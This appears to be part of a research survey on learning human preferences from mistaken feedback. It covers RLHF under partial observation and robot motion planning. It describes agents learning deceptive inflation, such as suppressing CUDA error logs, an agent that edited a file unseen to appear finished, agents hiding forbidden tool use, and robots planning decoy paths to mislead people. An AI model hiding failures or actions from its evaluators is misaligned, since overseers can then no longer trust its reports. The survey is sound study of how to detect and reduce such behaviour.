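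Marklund and Van Roy prove that their approach works in principle under two conditions. First, some reward function must describe the person's preferences between complete futures. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after the first to the one they imagine after the second. These imagined futures can be quite wrong, but they must all come from one fixed idea of how the agent behaves and how the world works. Under that idea, the starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Any rewards and V that fit all the person's choices then give a reward function that ranks futures as the person does.

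They illustrated this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them falsely believed that the grid wrapped around. The two people made different choices, but the learner recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours.

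The learner can save effort by comparing clips that end in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. For the same reason, false beliefs about ice make no difference when people compare finished walks by their summed rewards.

However, the method works only if people judge clips as the model assumes. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret under false beliefs, neither their method nor the two alternatives they compare it with reliably recovers the right reward function. In the treasure example, the learner would conclude that moving left off the grid is rewarding in itself, and the robot would keep pushing against the wall. This is a serious limitation because regret fitted real preferences better than summed reward did in the earlier study. The proof also assumes that the person can see the states that matter to them, and Marklund and Van Roy did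 not test the method on real people.

Lang and Forré study a related correction for feedback from people who are wrong about what the agent did, rather than about what will happen next. If an owner praises a vacuum because they think it cleaned under the sofa, the learner should credit cleaning under the sofa, whether or not the vacuum did so. Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present. If the person's beliefs vary enough across the clips, the learner can work out how much they value each feature. But if the owner always assumes that a vacuum that cleans under the sofa also cleans under the bed, the learner can't tell from their praise which one they value.

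A learner can correct for mistaken feedback without an exact copy of the person's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent the person's features and beliefs, and if the feedback is varied enough to determine the model's values. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is theoretical.

### Could enough data settle the question?

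*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a learner cannot infer what a person wants from any amount of observed behaviour without making assumptions about how that person thinks. It models a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner includes everything between wanting and acting, such as skill, bias and false belief. The learner sees only the policy, p(R) = π.

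Someone who always chooses the long path could want the robot to reach the goal and believe the ice is there. They could also know that the ground is firm but hate edges, or want the robot to fall but plan so badly that they always choose the option that prevents it. All three explanations fit the same choices. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the learner can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the learner knows the person's policy perfectly.

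Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, negating both gives another explanation that is only slightly longer. One of the simplest explanations is that the person has no preferences and just happens to behave this way. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

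The first part of the argument has a one-line proof, but the part about simplicity is less certain. It depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is complex. They also accept that people understand each other's wishes fairly well. They explain this by saying that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. A learner would need similar assumptions.

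Gong and Zhang reply that this result doesn't apply to their problem in the same way. They write the rating process as C(R, M) = Γ, where C turns a person's reward function R and beliefs M into ratings Γ. If C can be anything, the learner can pick any reward function and adjust C until the ratings fit. Gong and Zhang fix C in advance with their rating formula, which leaves only R and M unknown, so the learner can't suppose that a person is trying to fail.

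The reply is correct, but it leaves two problems. Different combinations of wishes and beliefs can produce the same ratings, as Gong and Zhang acknowledge. One user of the cliff paths may fear falls and believe there is ice, while another knows that the ground is firm and dislikes each edge tile by 21.5 points. Both expect about −82 from the short path and −2 from the long one, so ratings of these two paths cannot distinguish the users, however many are collected. The method's choice between such explanations depends on its prior assumptions, which may favor the wrong one.

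The other problem is that C is a guess about how people rate actions. If real raters don't compare each action with an imagined ideal, the method may account for the difference by attributing to them a belief or wish they don't have.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn C from data instead. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants on some of the tasks. Their simulated people included an overconfident one, who took risky routes because they underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one, who made long detours around dangers. Learning how these people planned improved accuracy, but the neural network that imitated their planning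 was imprecise, which reduced accuracy by much more. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with known facts about human bias.

### How far does an error in the human model spread?

Every method so far uses a simplified model of people, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives an optimistic answer and a pessimistic one, which concerns the worst case. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like but makes the learner's squared error more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

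Their optimistic result is an average over the data a person might produce:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence measures how differently the real and assumed person would act in the situations the real person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making an outcome more rewarding never makes a person less likely to pursue it once they have begun to prefer it. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but describe a simple navigation task where it fails.

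For false beliefs about dynamics, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest gap between the person's believed probabilities and the ones the learner assumes they believe. If the learner halves this gap, it halves the limit. But the limit can be too high to be of much use. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.9, it is 800Δ, so a gap of just 0.01 allows a divergence of 8. Two policies that far apart can behave completely differently.

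The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were much less alarming. In simulated grids, some demonstrators underestimated how often the robot would go the wrong way, and the error in the learned reward grew more slowly than the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator. The researchers also collected Lunar Lander attempts from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. When they moved the learner's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this human policy, the learned reward became more accurate. In all these tests, however, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of a landing pad. A household robot would have to infer many, and could adjust any of them to account for behaviour that was really caused by a false belief.

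Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object to Hong and colleagues measuring the distance between reward functions by subtracting their values, because two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

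*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under nearly all models of behaviour, a learner that is wrong about the dynamics may infer a reward function that recommends the wrong policy. In the cliff example, suppose ice gives a one-third chance of falling at each step onto an edge tile. A penalty of 100 for each fall then lowers expected reward as much as a penalty of 33.3 for each of those steps, so someone who believes the ground is icy will behave the same way under either penalty. On firm ground, the first penalty never applies, but the second takes 133 points off the short path. A robot therefore can't learn what to do on firm ground from behaviour that fits both penalties.

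These results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe what usually happens under favourable conditions and the other two papers describe what can't be ruled out. Together they suggest that a better model of people's beliefs will often improve what a robot learns, but that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a correct result.

### Asking questions that separate the explanations

Two newer user studies address a related problem, in which the robot has detected that it missed something people care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a real robot arm by demonstration. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first acted on what it had learned so far, and in a third, it first explained which feature of the task it was uncertain about.

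*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used comparisons instead, in a task where a robot had to keep a mug upright and stay away from a laptop and a person. The robot chose each new question based on earlier answers, and its questions to some participants included an explanation of which feature it was unsure about. The researchers told all participants the objectives at the start, so the study examined how well people communicate what they want, not whether a learner can detect that a person is wrong about the world.

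Still, well-chosen questions could also help with false beliefs. The user who fears falls and the user who hates edges give the same answers about the two original paths, but they disagree about a short path with a fence along the cliff. One question about the fenced path would let the learner tell them apart, provided it has considered that the user might have a false belief.

The learner could also try to change the belief instead of working around it. Gong and Zhang mention that the simplest use of an inferred belief is to tell the person about it. Dandekar and colleagues see their priming experiment as a possible first step towards aligning raters' beliefs with what an agent can do, though they don't propose calculating the ideal beliefs for a rater.

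## Which behaviour earns the most approval from someone who misreads what they see?

*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes using the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Evaluators watched on video, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators knew what a grasp was, but on a flat video a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The account doesn't give figures for how often this fooled the evaluators.

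A made-up example shows why faking a grasp can earn more approval than attempting one. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 point and a fake one 0. When the hand covers the object, evaluators think there is an 80% chance that it has a grip, so they score both kinds of grasp 0.8. A real attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fails and scores 0, so it averages 0.48. Hovering in front of the camera scores 0.8 every time. Because evaluators give real and fake grasps the same score, training favours whichever behaviour more reliably makes the hand appear to hold the object.

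### From true return to apparent return

Lang and colleagues develop a general theory of this problem, in which only the agent sees the full state of its environment. If the observer's belief B gives a probability to each trajectory that might have taken place, the apparent return of a trajectory s is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

where o(s) is what the observer sees when s takes place, and G(s′) is the true return of s′. The observer's wishes determine G, so they are never wrong about what they want. Their belief about what happened can be any set of probabilities, sensible or not.

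Standard RLHF is based on the assumption that the observer saw everything. With enough comparisons, the learner recovers G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. Training then finds the policy with the highest average apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove this for deterministic observations, where a given state always looks the same to the observer, although different states may look alike. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

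### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An observer can be wrong about a trajectory in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

If a run is worth 3 and looks worth 5, its overestimation error is 2 and its underestimation error is 0. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these values over the runs it produces.

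Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the best policy's but its true return is lower too. As an example of overjustification, suppose a PhD student has one hour a week with their advisor and could explain last week's work in 15 minutes. If they spend the whole hour explaining it, the advisor gets a more accurate picture of the work, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

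Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception in which a system regularly causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return. Compared with a truly best policy that is not also best by apparent return, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. At least one of the two errors is zero for any trajectory, so

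G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s)

The same equation holds for a policy's averages. Suppose the trained policy looks better than the truly best one by x points and is actually worse by y points, where both numbers are positive. Subtracting the equation for the best policy from the equation for the trained one gives

x + y = (rise in average overestimation) + (fall in average underestimation)

The left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. A rise in overestimation, together with the higher apparent return, is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation, together with the lower true return, is overjustification.

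The theorem assumes deterministic observations, unlimited comparisons, an observer who follows the choice formula, and training that finds the best-looking policy. It doesn't show that RLHF must go wrong, because the best-looking policy may also be the best. It also sets no upper or lower bound on how much worse a bad policy is than the best one.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that installs software while the observer reads a log of the results. In one example, the agent installs Nvidia graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The observer dislikes hidden failures, so they carry an extra penalty, set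 to 1 point in the numbers below.

A successful CUDA installation appears in the log either way. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. If the observer assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the apparent return is then 1 − 6h.

A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. The observer rates a silent log higher than that whenever h, the probability they assign to silence hiding a failure, is below 5/6 (about 83%). An observer can therefore be 80% sure that the agent hid a failure and still reward it for doing so, because they think it's possible that nothing went wrong.

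The table shows the average returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time and the observer's suspicion, h, is 50%.

| Behaviour | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides the errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the observer overestimates the policy by an average of 1.5 points.

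If the observer's suspicion is above 83%, RLHF selects honest logging. The threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the number of points the observer deducts for a hidden failure, so a penalty of 5 would lower it to 50%. In this case, greater suspicion or a larger penalty solves the problem.

### When suspicion makes things worse

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Trying to install it is no longer worthwhile, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The observer believes there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure.

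| Behaviour | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

RLHF selects the attempt with full logging, which is a case of overjustification. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, and gives up 3.5 points of true return, because an agent that stops looks as if it is hiding something.

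A more trusting observer doesn't help. If h is 50%, hiding errors looks worth −0.7, compared with −2 for stopping and −2.5 for logging errors. Hiding errors looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, while a success produces a better one. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

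In their other example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the log records only failed NumPy installations. A "verbose" option also records successes, but it fills the log with output that the observer would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. The NumPy installation works half the time.

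If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the agent either installed it quietly or never tried. The table shows what happens when the observer believes the chance of a quiet success is 90%, and when they believe it is 10%.

| Behaviour | True return | Apparent return, 90% trust | Apparent return, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
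| Install NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting observer, the agent does nothing and gets credit for an installation that never happened. If the observer is suspicious, the agent produces unwanted output to prove that it did the work. It switches between these behaviours at 30% trust. Installing quietly is the right choice, but it never earns the most approval because it can fail visibly, whereas doing nothing always leaves a silent log.

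The trusting case also shows that the two definitions overlap. Doing nothing is deceptive inflation, but it technically counts as overjustification too, even though the agent hasn't justified anything. It qualifies because it has a lower true return than quiet installation and removes the small underestimate, 0.25 points on average, that quiet installation produces.

### Why no fixed attitude is enough

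These failures would disappear if the observer knew the agent's exact policy, understood the environment perfectly and updated their beliefs correctly. Lang and colleagues, who call this case unrealistic, prove that for such an observer a policy's average apparent return equals its average true return.

In the CUDA example, this observer would know that a silent log is harmless if the agent always stops after installing the drivers, and that the same log means a failure if the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors. An ordinary observer who doesn't know the policy has to give a silent log the same score in both cases. Their suspicion of a silent log may be right for one policy but wrong for another that training could select.

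The observer also can't always correct the problem by answering comparisons differently. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has three options. Option C is the best, but it occasionally produces the same result as option A. When C goes as intended, it looks exactly like option B, which is worse. If the observer prefers what they see after B and C, the agent chooses B, because B produces that view every time. If they prefer what they see after A, the agent chooses A, so neither preference leads it to choose C.

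Training can reward an agent for hiding bad luck. Suppose a robot sometimes starts in a flooded room, where it loses 10 points, and can earn 1 point by going through the hallway on its way to the dock. The observer can't tell the flooded room from the hallway, where other runs start. If the robot goes straight to the dock, the observer sees one unclear step and thinks each starting place is equally likely, so the run looks worth −4.5. If it goes through the hallway first, the observer sees two unclear steps and knows it started in the flooded room, so the run looks worth −9. Training therefore rewards the robot for going straight to the dock, giving up a real point to keep the observer unsure. If the flooded room earned 10 points and the hallway lost 1, the robot would instead give up a point to reveal a lucky start.

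A policy can also be better than it looks and still be a poor choice. Suppose two actions worth 10 and −100 look the same to an observer, and so do two others worth 4 and 2. If the observer thinks both possibilities in each pair are equally likely, they score each action in the first pair −45 and each in the second 3. The agent may choose the action worth 4, which the observer underestimates, but it misses the action worth 10. The gap between apparent and true return therefore doesn't measure how good a policy is.

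### What a learner gains by modelling the observer

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats the observer as having seen everything. If the learner is instead given what the observer saw and believed, it can look for a return function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the same choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings from the installation examples.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | Learner that models the observer | Best behaviour |
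|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

The learner that models the observer finds the best behaviour in three cases, while standard RLHF finds it in none. The learner fails in the remaining case because the observer's feedback doesn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The observer values both kinds of success at 10. If they think the two are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the values average 10. Values of 30 with suppression and −10 without it would fit just as well, and an agent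 trained on those values would hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. They prove that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any change that meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the observer's beliefs for everything they might see, and it must come from some way of assigning rewards to states. More comparisons can't reduce the ambiguity, because all of these return functions predict the same choices.

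In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero. The observer is unsure only about what a silent log after Python means, and the learner can work out the value of stopping from other runs that contain the same states. Suppose stopping is worth 0, and an observer who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of being a quiet success gives it a score of 4.5. The learner can then calculate that a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

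The CUDA case with 10% success has the same kind of ambiguity as the one that failed, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. So only the two NumPy results show the method working as the theory predicts.

A learner that models the observer's beliefs can do worse than standard RLHF, which ignores them. Suppose actions A and B are each worth 1 and look the same, while action C is worth 2 and looks different. Standard RLHF correctly chooses C. If the observer thinks A and B are equally likely, a learner that models this belief can determine only that A and B average 1. It could assign 11 to A and −9 to B, and then choose A. To avoid this, the learner needs a good rule for choosing among the return functions that fit the feedback, or a way to act cautiously when those functions disagree.

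The learner also needs to know the observer's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes a correspondingly small error in the inferred return function. Their limit on the second error can still be large if the observer's beliefs barely distinguish between the possibilities.

Another approach is to give the observer more information, as the white lines did for people watching the robot hand. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort with a few that take more, in which the person sees everything, or letting the observer ask the agent what happened.

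Asking the agent raises a further problem, because its answers also come from training. Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfectly correct feedback during training can't guarantee an honest agent if that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. Suppose developers check an AI weather reporter's answers against a wind gauge. While the gauge works, an agent that reports its best estimate of the wind can give the same answers as one that predicts the gauge's reading, so the feedback can't favour the honest one. Their answers differ only once the gauge jams. The result doesn't imply that every agent trained this way will become dishonest.

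### Observers who think in broader concepts

The installation examples assume that the observer gives a probability to every possible sequence of events. This is manageable with a handful of log messages but not with thousands of lines of code. Lang and Forré's lists of features, such as "this code is simple" or "this code has a security hole", avoid this problem. The true and apparent returns use the same values for the features but different strengths:

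true return = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature)

apparent return = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

This section covers people who see everything but don't understand it. For example, a person may read every line of a mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four blocks of code based on security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One block contains a security hole, but the person thinks none of them does, so the ratings don't reveal how the person feels about security holes. A learner could conclude that the person likes them, and nothing in the feedback would contradict it.

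The researchers then add a fifth block with a security hole that the person does notice. Suppose valid code adds 2 points and a security hole subtracts 10. The person gives the new block −8 and the block with the missed hole 2, although both have the same features. If the learner knows what the person believed about each block, it can attribute the 10-point difference to the security hole and correct the score of the block with the missed hole to −8.

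The observer must sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters, but doesn't have to catch every instance. The learner must also know which problems the observer missed, and developers may not have a reliable way to find them.

Lang and Forré also study an observer whose concepts are coarser than the agent's, in an example based on the robot hand. A hand and a button each occupy one square of a 2-by-2 grid, and the person wants the hand to press the button. The agent distinguishes all 16 combinations of positions. The person ignores the scene's orientation, so they recognise only three arrangements: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally across from it. They also view the grid from below, which hides part of the hand's position.

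The learner can keep its own 16 categories if it assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have the same reward. In this example, it also knows in advance that only the pressing action can earn a reward.

With these assumptions, the ambiguity disappears. One recording can only show a press with the hand diagonally across from the button, so the feedback on it gives the value of that press. A second could show either that press or one with the hand next to the button, so the learner can work out the other value too. A third gives the value of a press on the button itself. Without the assumption about rotated and mirrored scenes, the learner could wrongly reward a press in one position and penalise it in the mirror image. These errors would cancel out in everything the person sees, so the person's feedback couldn't reveal them.

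For real systems, nobody can write down a full list of a person's concepts, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models. The learner would infer the person's values by fitting their feedback to representations that reflect what they understood, then apply those values to representations of what the agent did.

Getting a model to represent the person's misunderstanding is difficult. If the person lacks some information, developers can withhold the same information from the model. If the person sees everything but misunderstands it, the proposals are more speculative. Developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier version with less training. A prompted model might imitate human mistakes in its answers while still representing the truth internally. An earlier version might make different mistakes from the person's.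 Lang and Forré haven't tested any of these ideas.

### Evidence beyond toy examples

In Lang and colleagues' very simple experiments, a simulated observer gave exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible runs. The learned behaviour matched the predictions at every tested setting of the CUDA example and at all but four of the NumPy example. These results confirm the calculations but don't test the model of the observer.

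Lang and Forré cite other researchers' experiments with simulated overseers. In one, the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model appeared to have completed a checklist because it had edited a file without the evaluator's knowledge. Other researchers have found similar effects when people with limited time judge a language model's answers or code.

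*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) tests language-model agents on role-playing, online shopping and searching for answers to questions. The agents could take actions that the rater didn't see, such as using forbidden tools. Some behaved deceptively in the role-playing and shopping tasks even before further training. Reinforcement learning for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks.

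The paper also proposes a correction to the evaluation process, which brought deception close to zero. In the search and shopping tasks, the corrected agents had the highest rates of success without forbidden tools, so they didn't become honest just by giving up. These results are much stronger evidence than the installation examples that the problem can affect capable agents and that developers can reduce it. But hidden actions substantially improved the agents' success in these tests, so the near-100% figure doesn't show how often deception would arise in tasks where hidden actions help little.

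## How do robots move when novices must be able to read their intentions?

A robot can also help observers by planning around what they will conclude. Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table and two bottles remain. If the person can tell early which bottle the robot is reaching for, they can pick up the other one. Roboticists call motion "legible" when it makes the robot's goal easy to recognize early.

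Most robots that move to make their intentions clear plan their movements using a model of an observer, and haven't learned from people's ratings. Novices, people with little experience of robots, may then watch the robot in an experiment, but their reactions don't change how it moves.

### Guessing a goal from a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. Similarly, a diary in its author's usual scrawl is predictable to anyone who knows the author, but may not be legible.

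The model assumes that observers expect efficient motion. A cost C measures inefficiency, for example by the length of the path, and

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

The modelled observer infers the goal with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was to begin with and how well it explains the movement. If the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability of a goal G is proportional to

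P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. A goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the movement would be on the way to it. The legibility of a whole path is then

legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where G* is the true goal and f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time, such as the time remaining. Legibility is therefore the average probability the observer gives to the true goal, with early moments counting most.

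In a made-up example, two objects sit 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the one on the right, but the observer thinks both are equally likely targets. The robot loses 1 point for every 5 cm it moves. It could go straight to the object, or it could move diagonally, 10 cm forward and 10 cm to the right, and then straight ahead.

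When the hand has moved 20 cm forward on the direct path, it is 20.6 cm from the right object and 25 cm from the left one. The 4.4 cm difference corresponds to 0.88 points, so the probability of the right object is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.88)), or 71%. On the exaggerated path, the distances are 20 and 28.3 cm, and the probability is 84%.

| Forward progress | Probability of right object, direct path | Probability of right object, exaggerated path |
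|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 84% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 92% |

If these four moments have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the direct path has a legibility of 0.60 and the exaggerated path 0.69. But the exaggerated path is 7% longer, and its predictability is only 56% of the direct path's. The direct path is ambiguous because its first part would also be a fairly efficient way to reach the left object, so the hand has to move inefficiently to rule that object out.

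The exaggeration in Dragan and Srinivasa's robot came from maximising the legibility formula, not from an explicit instruction to exaggerate, and its size depends on the scene. The robot exaggerates more when objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is direct, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. Near an obstacle, the most legible path can pass closer to the obstacle than people would expect.

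### Do novices read motion this way?

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. The reach followed either a direct or an exaggerated path.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. They scored zero for a wrong answer, and more for a correct answer the earlier they gave it. They averaged 6.75 on the exaggerated paths and 5.73 on the direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of path was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small compared with the variation between people.

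Others drew the path they expected before watching, then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support.

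These people had different mental models of what HERB could do, so no single path would have been predictable to all of them. The formulas require a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, and that function seemed to differ for every observer. A robot could try to learn the cost function from an observer's own demonstrations, or people could become familiar with how the robot moves.

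### When the model stops describing people

The cost of the path so far is the same whichever object the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out when the modelled observer compares the objects. Suppose the hand in the example above swung a metre to the right in its first 10 cm of forward progress. The formula would give the object on the right a 98% probability because it is still the easier one to reach from there, but a real person would probably think the robot was broken.

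Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, in some scenes with two objects, maximising legibility can make a path more and more unpredictable without limit. Their remedy is to maximise legibility only among paths that satisfy

C(path) ≤ β

They call this limit a trust region, because the model of the observer can be trusted only inside it.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven levels of exaggeration, from the direct path up to a β of 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person watched one slowed-down video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one, and legibility was highest at a β of 40.

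The researchers expected the score to fall at some larger β, but it didn't fall significantly. Most people had stopped the most exaggerated video to answer near the start, and others had waited until the end, so the score could have missed confusion in between. To check, the researchers showed another 90 people the first half of a path and asked which goal the dot was heading for and how confident they were. Both accuracy and confidence were higher with a β of 40 than with the direct path or a β of 320. People who saw the path with a β of 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001), a possibility the model doesn't include.

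A model of an observer that is accurate for ordinary movements can still fail when a computer optimises against it, because the search moves towards unusual behaviour that earns a high score. The cap prevents the worst failures but doesn't correct the model. The best value of β also depends on the scene and the observer, so 40 won't suit every case. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another form of control, a system with an adjustable level of legibility, but its tests used only simulated reaching tasks, with no human observers.

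### Misleading an observer with the same formulas

A robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one hides it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan) describes three ways to hide the goal. The robot can maximise the probability that an observer assigns to a decoy object, alternate between suggesting the decoy and suggesting the real target, or keep the two looking equally likely for as long as possible. Misleading people is this robot's stated objective, whereas in deceptive inflation an agent can learn to mislead them without being asked to.

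With two objects, the decoy method amounts to minimising legibility. In the example above, the hand would swing left first. After moving 30 cm forward, it would be directly in front of the left object, and the modelled observer would be 92% sure of the wrong target. The hand would then cross to the right.

Dragan tested the three methods on 313 people, who watched a disc move up to one of six points on its path and guessed its goal. The decoy method misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path. In a test with 120 people, the decoy method also misled viewers when HERB's arm used it. One person reasoned that the arm's initial motion would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. The formulas rely on people making this inference. When the arm changed direction, some viewers explained the change away, for instance as an adjustment to get the right angle on the bottle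 they had already guessed.

In a further experiment, 12 people played a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards people trusted it less and rated it a better opponent, but only seven thought it meant to deceive them. Two of the others thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. The remaining three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, a mistake observers may make when they don't know what a robot's arm can do.

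### Robots that exploit the assumption of rational action

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a similar problem in which a person tries to infer how costly a task is for the robot. A "trusting" person in its model assumes that the robot acts only to achieve its own objective, never to influence the person's beliefs.

In their main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Each gets 1 point for every plate that ends up on the table, whoever carried it, and loses points for effort:

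effort penalty per round = θ × (plates carried)²

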